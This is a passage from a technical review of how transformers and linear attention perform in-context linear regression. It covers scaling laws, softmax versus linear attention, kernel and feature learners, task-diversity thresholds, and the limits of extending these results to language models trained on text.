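The depth term follows from the stability of gradient descent. A step size above 2/λ_1 makes the error grow in the strongest direction. With L steps of size near 1/λ_1, the network learns direction k only if Lλ_k/λ_1 is at least about 1, which holds for roughly the first L^(1/ν) directions. The rest contribute an error of order L^(−β). A network of width W can represent about W directions, which leaves an error of order W^(−νβ).

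Increasing only depth or only width eventually stops helping. They are balanced when these two errors are equal, so the best depth grows as W^ν. Doubling the width therefore doubles the best depth if ν = 1 and quadruples it if ν = 2.

The training-time exponent depends on how the model is trained. It is β/(2+β) for gradient flow directly on Γ, but 5β/(5β+2) when the query, key, value and input matrices are trained separately from a small initialisation, with the output weights fixed. For β = 1, it rises from 1/3 to 5/7, while the depth exponent stays the same.

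Softmax attention can change the depth law. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same randomly rotated covariances and confirms that the exponent for linear attention depends on the variances. But one softmax layer solves the paper's version of the regression task at any spectrum, because it can find the example that matches the query and copy its output. In a harder task, where the target is the average output of the two examples most similar to the query, the softmax error falls as 1/L towards a plateau for every spectrum tested. The layers in this model act as separate predictors whose outputs are averaged, so the differences between layers average out but the errors common to all layers remain.

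The copying result requires the query to repeat an example in the prompt. With Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, the number of examples needed to find one close to the query grows exponentially with d, so the result has little bearing on prompts with a few examples per dimension.

### Softmax attention on Gaussian prompts

Softmax attention gives example i a weight proportional to exp(b·x_i), where b depends linearly on the query, and uses these weights to average the outputs. Multiplying a Gaussian density with covariance Λ by exp(b·x) gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and mean Λb. On an infinitely long prompt, the inputs therefore have weighted average Λb and the outputs have weighted average w·Λb. Both are linear in the query, like the output of linear attention.

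Boursier and Boyer build on this identity in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*. For prompts of length M, they bound the expected squared difference from the infinite-prompt output by a constant times (log M)/M^c, where c and the constant depend on the dimension and the attention weights. The bound proves convergence but gives no usable estimate of how long a prompt must be.

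The unevenness of the weights gives a rough estimate of the noise in the average. When a few examples get most of the weight, the average is as noisy as an equally weighted average over fewer examples. For Gaussian inputs, this effective number of examples is about M exp(−b·Λb). If Λ = I and b = ωx_query, it is about M exp(−dω²), because |x_query|² is about d.

He and colleagues trained such layers with several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation whose outputs the layer adds up. After training from random weights, each head was described by two numbers, the ω above and an output weight μ. For signal variance 1, their approximate excess risk is

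```
(1 − Σ_h μ_h ω_h)²  +  ((1 + σ²)/M) Σ_h Σ_j μ_h μ_j exp(d ω_h ω_j)
```

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. With a single head, minimising over ω and μ gives ω = 1/√d and

excess risk ≈ (1 + σ²) / (1 + σ² + α/e), where e ≈ 2.718.

A single softmax head is therefore about as accurate as one linear attention layer given a prompt e times shorter. A small ω would make the weights more even, but the head would mostly output the plain average of the y_i, which does not depend on the query.

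Two heads avoid this problem. If their values of ω are opposite, and their values of μ are too, the plain averages cancel and the differences add up. The best excess risk then approaches

(1 + σ²) / (1 + σ² + α)

as ω goes to zero and μ grows to compensate. This is exactly the high-dimensional risk of the tuned gradient step. In the setting that He and colleagues used for training (d = 5, M = 40, σ² = 0.1), the formulas give 0.27 for one head and 0.12 for two. Their trained two-head layer had ω = ±0.13 and μ of about ±3.5. For that ω, the formula puts the best μ at ±3.4 and the risk within 0.001 of its limit. More heads brought no improvement, since they either shared the work of these two or shrank to zero.

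The risk formula for the gradient step is exact in the limit, but the one for softmax is an approximation. The simplest stated bound on its error is of order dH²/M^(1/5) for H heads. This bound is small only when M is much larger than d⁵, so for prompts with a few examples per dimension, the support for the formula comes from experiments.

Softmax still has one exact advantage over linear attention. The weights of each head sum to one, so adding a constant to every y_i raises the outputs of both heads by that constant times μ. The two changes cancel and the prediction stays the same, whereas in linear attention the shift acts as label noise. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* gives a similar reason for keeping the normalisation, which is robustness to changes in the input mean. Its closed-form risk applies to a simplified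 function that imitates softmax, and the paper checks the match with true softmax numerically.

He and colleagues also report that softmax attention generalises to longer prompts better than linear attention. Their linear attention sums over the examples without dividing by M, so this advantage does not apply to the version used here.

Stacked softmax layers behave like stacked linear ones when the prompts are long. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that K softmax layers approximate K gradient steps, assuming the long-prompt approximation holds uniformly across layers.

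This equivalence depends on the Gaussian distribution. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies inputs drawn from two Gaussian clusters, where the best prediction is a nonlinear function of the query. One softmax layer with two heads can achieve the lowest possible risk, but linear attention cannot at any depth, because its output is always linear in the query in the infinite-prompt limit. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025), Duranthon, Marion and colleagues find a similar gap when the output depends on only one item at a random position in the sequence. Softmax can concentrate on that item, while linear attention still averages in the others. In Gaussian regression, the information about w is spread evenly over all the examples, so there is no particular example for softmax to select.

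### Kernel regression without learned features

A common explanation for the success of neural networks is feature learning, in which training changes the quantities a network computes from its input. Kernel regression does no feature learning. It predicts using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the kernel, and is equivalent to linear regression on a fixed and possibly infinite list of features. If in-context generalisation needed feature learning, kernel regression would fail on new tasks.

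One-layer linear attention is already a partial counterexample. Lu and colleagues' ridge fit of Γ is kernel regression whose features are the d² products of a query coordinate and an entry of g. However, those features come from the attention layer and are the right ones for this task.

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) remove this built-in help. They write the whole prompt as one long vector and use kernels that depend only on the lengths of two such vectors and their inner product. The kernels therefore don't mark which numbers are outputs or which output belongs to which input. Pretraining prompts use a fixed list of k tasks.

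As the number of pretraining prompts grows, kernel regression learns polynomials in the prompt of increasing degree. The degree-one part predicts with the average of the listed tasks. The useful part has degree three and consists of the products y_i(x_i·x_query), summed over the examples. For tasks with mean zero and equal variance in all directions, it recovers on average a fraction

M/(M + d + 1)

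of w. This is the best noiseless step size for one gradient step, so the kernel arrives at the same predictor as linear attention. A later degree-five part includes terms like those a second gradient step would add.

Other parts of degree five and above depend on third- and higher-order statistics of the task list, such as its skewness. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so learning these higher-order statistics improves predictions on the listed tasks but usually harms those on new ones. In a network with fixed random features, the error on new tasks fell as the number of pretraining prompts grew from about 10⁵ to 10⁶, and rose again after about 10⁷. Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalisation here is a form of underfitting, since the model does well on new tasks only before it has fully fitted its training objective.

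On this account, the number of tasks matters less than their statistics. Turnbull and Simon pretrained the random-feature network in three dimensions on only four task vectors, which pointed to the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that they had mean zero and equal variance in every direction. The network predicted almost perfectly on new tasks and had not begun to memorise after 10⁹ prompts. This is consistent with the earlier formula for linear attention, in which the gap between old and new tasks is zero when every eigenvalue of R is 1. Removing some higher-order statistics from the task list also delayed memorisation in 12-layer transformers.

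The kernel's generality requires more pretraining data. It has to fit about M²d²/2 quadratic features that are irrelevant to the answer before it can learn the useful degree-three part. For d = 20 and M = 40, this takes about 320,000 prompts, whereas Γ in linear attention has 400 entries. The calculation approximates the kernel and assumes that each degree is much harder to learn than the one before. Turnbull and Simon check these steps numerically on small problems but do not prove them.

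### Rules that are nonlinear in one direction

Feature learning has a clearer advantage when the rule is nonlinear. In a single-index task, the output is y = f(w·x) for a nonlinear function f, of which one-layer linear attention learns only the linear part. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compare two ways of adding the missing nonlinearity:

- The kernel learner computes a fixed list of polynomial features of each input and then applies linear attention to those features.
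- The feature learner applies linear attention to the original inputs and passes the resulting number through a learned function.

Both train their attention weights, so "kernel" here means only that the features of each input are fixed.

Their inputs lie on a sphere, which is close to Gaussian in high dimension. Write c_k for the coefficient of the degree-k part of f in Hermite polynomials, scaled so that the squares c_k² sum to 1. With unlimited pretraining prompts and tasks, no noise and M = N = αd, Gu and colleagues prove that the errors converge to

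```
kernel learner:     1  −  c_1² r
feature learner:    1  −  Σ c_k² r^k

where  r = αc_1² / (1 + αc_1²)
```

provided the kernel learner's features include the linear ones. For a rule with c_1² = 3/4 and c_2² = 1/4, two examples per dimension give r = 0.6. The errors are 0.55 and 0.46. At this prompt length, the kernel learner does no better than plain linear attention, because its quadratic features have no effect yet.

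The difference comes from what each learner has to estimate in a prompt. The kernel learner needs a coefficient for every feature, and there are about d^k/k! features of degree k, so it needs on the order of d^k examples to recover that part of f. The feature learner only has to find the direction w, which takes on the order of d examples, because it already learned the shape of f in pretraining. In 32 dimensions, the kernel learner recovers half of the linear part with about 43 examples but needs about 2,100 for half of the quadratic part. The theory requires c_1 ≠ 0, because linear attention on the original inputs can't find w if f has no linear part.

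For the case of limited pretraining, Gu and colleagues use the replica method and a Gaussian approximation, but they don't prove that either is valid for this model. Their predictions closely match their experiments. The table gives measured errors for the same rule in 32 dimensions, with 24 pretraining tasks and 1,024 examples per prompt. The kernel learner has 559 features per input.

| Pretraining prompts | Test tasks | Kernel learner | Feature learner |
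|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | old | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| 36,864 | new | 0.675 | 0.421 |
| 1,200,000 | old | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 1,200,000 | new | 0.657 | 0.354 |

Each learner's error peaks when the number of prompts is close to its number of attention weights, about 1,000 for the feature learner and 312,000 for the kernel learner. Past its peak, the kernel learner predicts old tasks better because its larger matrix can store more about the 24 tasks, but this extra capacity does not help on new tasks.

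Fixed features are also more robust to longer test prompts. A longer test prompt always lowers the kernel learner's error, as it does for linear attention with a fixed Γ. The feature learner's final function is tuned to the noise in its estimate at the pretraining length, so it may fit poorly when the test prompt is longer.

In-context generalisation therefore does not require feature learning in linear regression, where fixed kernels can predict on new tasks. Feature learning is not strictly necessary for single-index tasks either, because a kernel learner with the right polynomial features succeeds if it has enough tasks, pretraining prompts and examples. Learned features do change how much data is required. For the rule above, they reduce the number of examples needed in a prompt from the order of d² to the order of d.

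## Experiments on trained transformers and language models

Three kinds of experiment are relevant to the formulas. The first simulates the solvable model, fitting Γ to random pretraining prompts and comparing its error with the predicted curve, as Lu and colleagues did at d = 100. These simulations can show that a heuristic derivation or a high-dimensional limit is accurate, but they use the same simplified layer as the theory, so they provide no evidence about other networks. The second trains standard transformers on synthetic regression. These models include softmax, depth and MLP layers, but the experimenter still knows the task distribution and the best possible predictor. The third studies language models trained on text, which the theory is ultimately meant to explain. Nobody knows their task distribution, so their error can't be compared with the optimum.

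### Transformers that match least squares

Garg and colleagues trained their 12-layer transformer, which has the GPT-2 architecture and 9.5 million weights, from scratch on noiseless rules in 20 dimensions. Training ran for 500,000 steps, with 64 new prompts per step. The loss averaged the squared error over every position in the prompt, so a single network learned to predict after any number of examples up to 40. Training started with short prompts and five-dimensional inputs, and the prompt length and dimension grew in stages. Without this curriculum, the loss in 50 dimensions barely fell over the whole run.

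Least squares has no error from 20 examples onward. The transformer's error was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. With fewer than 20 examples, the transformer closely followed the minimum-norm solution.

The network also resembled least squares on prompts unlike those in training. Garg and colleagues added noise of variance 1 to the outputs, although the network had trained only on noiseless ones. Its error then peaked at close to 20 examples, as the error of least squares does. Neither linear attention nor well-tuned ridge regression has such a peak, so the peak is evidence that the network does something equivalent to inverting a matrix computed from the prompt. In another test, all the inputs lay in a random ten-dimensional subspace, which makes that matrix singular for any prompt length. The error was 0.036 with ten examples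 and 0.0014 with 20.

The same architecture learns a different predictor when the pretraining tasks change. When only three of the 20 coefficients were non-zero, the transformer did much better than least squares and about as well as Lasso, a regression method that favours sparse solutions. With five examples the errors were 0.58 for the transformer and 0.62 for Lasso, and with ten examples they were 0.09 and 0.08.

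### What a matching error reveals

Two predictors can have the same average error and still disagree on almost every prompt. In the worked example (d = 20, |w|² = 1, σ² = 0.25), least squares and the tuned gradient step have nearly equal excess risks at 32 examples, 0.455 and 0.448. Their errors are only weakly related. The part they share comes from the label noise, and its contribution to the average product of the two errors is ησ²d/M, or 0.086. The mean squared difference between the two predictions is therefore

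0.455 + 0.448 − 2 × 0.086 = 0.73.

The two methods' predictions differ more from each other than either does from the truth. Measuring only the average error at this prompt length would not distinguish them.

A match with the lowest possible error is more informative. The best predictor f* is the average of y given the prompt, so any other predictor f satisfies

E[(f − y)²] = E[(f* − y)²] + E[(f − f*)²].

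A predictor whose error is close to the minimum must therefore make nearly the same predictions as f*. The transformer of Garg and colleagues has an error of 0.0006 at 40 examples, which is also its mean squared distance from least squares.

Even this identifies only the function the network computes, and only on prompts from the distribution used in the comparison. Many procedures compute the least-squares solution, such as solving the equations by elimination, updating the solution after each example, or taking gradient steps until the coefficients stop changing. Distinguishing them requires testing prompts from other distributions, studying networks too small to reach the optimum, or examining the network's internals.

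### Depth, noise and internal quantities

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained their main transformer, which has 16 layers, on prompts of 40 examples, mostly in eight dimensions. They compared its predictions, rather than its errors, with those of several textbook methods, including least squares, nearest neighbours, one gradient step, and a single pass of stochastic gradient descent through the examples. On noiseless prompts, least squares was by far the closest. The mean squared difference between its predictions and the transformer's, divided by the dimension, was below 0.01 for almost every number of examples.

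When they added label noise, the network's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression. They trained on several combinations of noise variance and prior variance, and the best-fitting ridge penalty was always the noise variance divided by the prior variance, which is the Bayes-optimal choice. Pretraining thus set how much the network shrinks its estimates, as it does for Γ*.

Smaller networks resembled other methods. With noiseless data, the closest predictor depended on the number of layers:

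| Layers | Closest predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | one gradient step, but with a poor fit |
| 2 to 4 | ridge regression |
| 8 or more | least squares |

The poor fit in the first row may come from the input format. Akyürek and colleagues present x_i and y_i as separate items in the sequence, so a network has to join them before it can form the product y_i x_i. The linear attention layer in the theory receives each pair already joined.

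A few gradient steps leave the weights close to zero in poorly determined directions, much as a ridge penalty does, so the middle row does not show that these networks solve a ridge problem. A stack of gradient steps could look most like ridge regression at moderate depth and most like least squares at greater depth.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out either gradient descent or ridge regression. A fixed number of layers can take one gradient step on an example, using a hidden state of size proportional to d, or update a ridge solution to include one more example by adjusting a known matrix inverse, which needs a hidden state of order d². Trained networks came close to ridge regression with much smaller hidden states, about 16 units for d = 8 and 32 for d = 16, so they evidently do not use the second construction as written.

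The same authors froze a transformer trained in four dimensions and trained small networks, called probes, to recover two quantities from its activations. The probes could recover the sum Σ y_i x_i at around layer 7 of 16, and the least-squares coefficients at around layer 12. Any method that starts from Σ y_i x_i and then corrects for the inputs, such as repeated gradient steps or a direct solution, would produce this order. The probes had to be nonlinear to work well, whereas both constructions store these quantities in a form that a linear probe could read.

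A probe also shows only that the information is present. Akyürek and colleagues trained a control network on a task with fixed coefficients, which requires no learning from the prompt, and the probes did markedly worse on it. This makes it less likely that the probes did the regression themselves. The control doesn't establish that later layers use the probed quantities. Testing that would require changing the quantities and checking whether the prediction changes as expected.

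### Comparing trained weights with a gradient step

The trained weights of a single linear attention layer can be compared directly with weights constructed to perform a step of gradient descent. von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on noiseless prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions and compared it with one gradient step from zero, whose step size they tuned on 10,000 tasks. The losses were the same, and the predicted coefficients pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Averaging the trained and constructed weights left the loss unchanged, after a correction for the arbitrary scale of the two matrices. Both also got worse in the same way when the inputs or the task vectors were larger than in training.

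The experiment used inputs uniform between −1 and 1 rather than Gaussian, but the earlier correction for independent non-Gaussian coordinates still gives the exact error. It replaces the factor d + 1 = 11 with 9.8, and the best layer leaves 49.5% of the signal variance unexplained, compared with 52.4% for Gaussian inputs. The experiment therefore confirms the theory of the solvable layer, and the method it identifies performs poorly on this task.

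Deeper stacks of linear attention did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Two layers with shared weights matched a variant in which each step also transforms the inputs,

x_i ← (I − γ Σ x_j x_jᵀ) x_i.

This shrinks the prompt's inputs along the directions in which they vary most, which makes the remaining regression problem easier for gradient descent. Five layers with separate weights matched five such steps almost perfectly once von Oswald and colleagues tuned a step size and a γ for each layer. But averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss, so the evidence for five layers comes only from the predictions.

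Softmax and layer normalisation made the agreement worse. When x_i and y_i were separate items, a two-layer network matched the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the network's loss dropped, the first layer's output for each item began to depend on the next item. The first layer therefore probably joins inputs to outputs, and the second takes the gradient step. Training succeeded only when the first layer used softmax.

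In the early experiments, the algorithm that best describes how transformers perform regression depends on the depth, the noise and the architecture. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not reached a clear consensus for full transformers.

### A threshold in task diversity

All these networks trained on a practically unlimited supply of task vectors. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed list of k task vectors and used only those in pretraining, with new inputs and noise in every prompt. They trained their main model, an eight-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture, on 128 million prompts with d = 8, up to 16 examples and σ² = 0.25. Each coefficient had variance 1, so the signal variance was 8.

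The design allows a comparison with the memorising predictor, which is given the list of tasks and is optimal on them, and with ridge regression, which is optimal on new tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's error matched that of the memorising predictor, low on the listed tasks and high on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, the transformer approached ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor did. With 1,024 tasks, it was better than the memorising predictor on new tasks halfway between two listed ones, but still worse than ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression on these midway tasks.

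Raventós and colleagues define the threshold by the effect of more training on the same list of tasks. With fewer than about 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, doubling or quadrupling the number of prompts per step brought the network closer to the memorising predictor, as expected, because that predictor minimises the loss. With more than 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even on the listed tasks. The crossover was in the same place when they doubled the number of training steps instead.

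A network above the threshold fails to minimise its training loss and generalises better as a result. To test whether it had simply not trained for long enough, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller four-layer model for two million steps, or about a billion prompts. Its threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, the same as in a run a quarter as long. With few tasks, the small model first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, and the step at which it turned grew roughly as k^0.47. Above 2¹⁰ tasks, the turn came later than this rule predicts or did not come at all.

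This is good evidence against a simple delay. But each run was finite, and its learning rate fell towards the end, so a turn might still appear after much longer training. Turnbull and Simon observed such a late turn in their random-feature network.

Raventós and colleagues also considered whether the network blurs the listed tasks because it cannot store them precisely. They modified the memorising predictor by replacing each listed task with a small Gaussian distribution around it, and chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this smoothed predictor.

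The threshold rises with dimension. With the prompt length set to 2d and the ratio of signal to noise held fixed, a larger model gave

| Dimension d | Approximate threshold | Threshold divided by d |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2¹⁴ | 2,048 |
| 16 | 2¹⁵ | 2,048 |
| 32 | 2¹⁶ | 2,048 |

The transition point grows linearly with d, as in the theory of linear attention, but it is at about k = 2,000d rather than the k = d that the theory gives. A deep softmax transformer can store individual tasks, while linear attention stores only the directions in which the tasks vary, so the transformer can keep memorising long after the list of tasks spans the whole space.

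The effects of model size fit this account. Adding layers or widening the embeddings raised the threshold of the small model, though widening the embeddings had no effect on the main model. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but worsened the predictions.

### The pretraining error peak in nonlinear networks

The theory for finite pretraining data predicts an error peak when the number of prompts T is close to d². Lu and colleagues looked for this peak in four kinds of network: linear attention with separate key, query and value matrices, softmax attention alone, and stacks of two and three blocks, each combining softmax attention with an MLP. They used prompts with N = d examples, a new task for every prompt and σ² = 0.01. They trained each network on a fixed set of prompts until its training error stopped falling, which typically took 10,000 passes.

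All four had a peak, located where the training error first rises above zero. The error curves for d = 20, 40 and 80 roughly coincided when plotted against T/d². Lu and colleagues then fitted the position of the peak to a power of d:

| Network | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, full matrices | 1.87 |
| Softmax attention only | 1.66 |
| Two blocks with MLPs | 2.13 |
| Three blocks with MLPs | 2.08 |

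The theory predicts an exponent of 2, so the peak should move by a factor of 16 from d = 20 to d = 80. The fitted exponents imply factors between 10 and 19. For linear attention with full matrices, the peak was very close to T = d² in the larger dimensions, but the curves differed from one another near the peak. The curves for the deeper softmax networks separated when T was large, possibly because of the training procedure.

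The exponent is a limited test of the attention theory. These networks all have width d + 1, so their number of weights also grows as d². A general rule that the peak occurs when there are just enough training data to determine the weights would therefore predict the same exponent, whatever the network computes. Varying the width while keeping d fixed would separate the two explanations.

Lu and colleagues also measured the gap between the errors on old and new tasks in the two-block network, with 10d² prompts. The gap was close to zero by k = d or slightly earlier, and the curves for the three dimensions again coincided. Raventós and colleagues found a much higher threshold, 2,000d, but it measures something different. Their threshold is the list length above which further training no longer pushes the network towards memorising, while a small gap means that the network does about equally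 well on old and new tasks after a given amount of training. The experiments also used very different amounts of data. At d = 20, the two-block network was trained on 4,000 prompts, which were reused, whereas Raventós and colleagues trained on millions of new ones.

### Mismatched tasks and inputs

The misalignment error tr(C_test K)/d predicts how much the error of linear attention changes when the test tasks vary along different directions from the pretraining tasks. Letey and colleagues tested it on a transformer with two blocks of softmax attention and MLPs. They trained the transformer on 1,600 prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions, with task variances that fell as a power of their rank. The test tasks either had variances that fell at other rates or were confined to some of the directions.

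They compared four measures of mismatch by Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when a measure puts the test errors in exactly the right order:

| Measure | Spearman correlation with test error |
|---|---|
| Misalignment error, tr(C_test K) | 0.99 |
| Simplified version, tr(C_test F) | 0.98 |
| tr(C_test C_train⁻¹) | 0.96 |
| Centred kernel alignment (inverse) | 0.39 |

The theoretical measure has the highest rank correlation, but it is only slightly higher than that of the crude score in the third row. Rank correlation does not measure the size of the errors, so the result supports the predicted ordering of the test distributions but not the formula's values. All the test distributions had the same principal directions as the pretraining distribution, so rotated ones would test the formula further.

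Zhang and colleagues found that larger softmax transformers are also more robust to covariate shift than linear attention. Garg and colleagues tested a transformer on prompts of 40 examples, with all the inputs multiplied by a constant. Its error rose from 0.0006 to 0.043 when the inputs were doubled and to 0.58 when they were tripled. One layer of linear attention, tuned to the original inputs, would have errors of about 6 and 42 times the signal variance.

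The transformer is still not equivalent to least squares, which would have no error at any scale. Its error was 0.30 when the inputs were a third of their usual size. Scaling the task vector instead had little effect, with errors of at most 0.0016 for factors from one third to two, and 0.028 for a factor of three. Like linear attention, the transformer therefore handles changes in input scale worse than changes in task-vector scale, but its weakness is much milder.

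Garg and colleagues also tested inputs whose variances fall as 1/i² along randomly chosen directions. The transformer followed least squares up to ten examples, but then its error stopped falling. Larger networks did better on these prompts, sometimes by a wide margin even when their errors on ordinary prompts were almost the same. Two networks with nearly equal error on the pretraining distribution can therefore have learned procedures that differ in how well they generalise to other inputs.

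### Language models trained on text

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the results on synthetic regression do not show which algorithm a text-trained model uses. This would be true even if every synthetic experiment had matched gradient descent perfectly, because those networks were trained only on regression prompts, with a loss that rewards accurate regression at every position. A language model is trained to predict the next token of a text, and Raventós and colleagues point out that large text collections contain very few passages in the format of examples followed by a query. Pretraining on text may therefore produce a different algorithm.

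The original claims were more cautious than the phrase "transformers learn by gradient descent" suggests. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that in-context learning in language models arises from similar mechanisms, but they expect their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Their best argument for a connection is that the copying step in the two-layer network resembles induction heads, which are attention circuits that continue a pattern by copying what followed its earlier occurrence. Other researchers had already linked induction heads to in-context learning in language models. Even if language models share this copying step, they might use the copied items differently. Garg and colleagues also leave open how far large language models use learning algorithms of the kind they found.

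Garg and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues on tasks where language models succeed at in-context learning even though the outputs in the examples are chosen at random. No regression method can do this, because if the outputs carry no information about w, the average of y_i x_i is pure noise and the best prediction ignores it. In those tasks the examples must help in another way, for instance by indicating the topic and the form of the answer.

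This fits a different account of in-context learning, in which the examples help the model recognise a task from pretraining. The memorising predictor does this in the regression setting. Raventós and colleagues show that one architecture can either recognise pretraining tasks or solve new ones, depending on the number of pretraining tasks. They suggest that moderate task diversity might likewise let language models solve tasks unlike their training text, but they note that nobody knows how to divide a text collection into tasks and count them.

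Shuffling the examples in the prompt is a sharper test. Least squares, ridge regression and a gradient step on the whole prompt all depend on sums over the examples, so their predictions stay the same. In most language models each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the output can change. A large effect of order would be evidence against all three methods, but not against a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which takes one step per example and so depends on their order.

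*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on whether language models can replace models built for structured data such as tables and graphs. It distinguishes matching a specialised model's outputs from performing the same computation. Language models are competitive on tables when given only a few examples, the setting closest to in-context regression. But for some of the strongest of these results, Bordt and colleagues could not rule out that the model had memorised the benchmark. Synthetic regression avoids this problem because w is new in every prompt.

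Rezaee also describes experiments by Fatemi and colleagues, who kept the graph, the task and the model the same and changed only how the text described the graph. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Wording should affect a model less than this if it computes with the underlying structure. One could test regression prompts similarly by writing the same numbers in different formats or units and checking whether the predictions agree.

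A language model can also return the exact least-squares prediction by writing and running a short program, but the regression then takes place outside the network. Rezaee counts this as directing a computation rather than performing it. A test of in-context regression has to exclude such tools, and probably also written intermediate steps, because the theory describes a single pass through the network.

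Early tests with numbers were too easy to show whether language models perform regression. Garg and colleagues mention two studies in which GPT-3 achieved non-trivial accuracy on small tables and on problems in one or two dimensions, but with so few dimensions, averaging the outputs of the nearest examples also gives reasonable predictions. In 20 dimensions the methods give clearly different results, especially when the outputs are noisy and there are about as many examples as dimensions. Even then, the comparison should use the model's individual predictions as well as its average error, because there is no reason to expect a model trained on text to share the Gaussian prior that makes ridge regression optimal.
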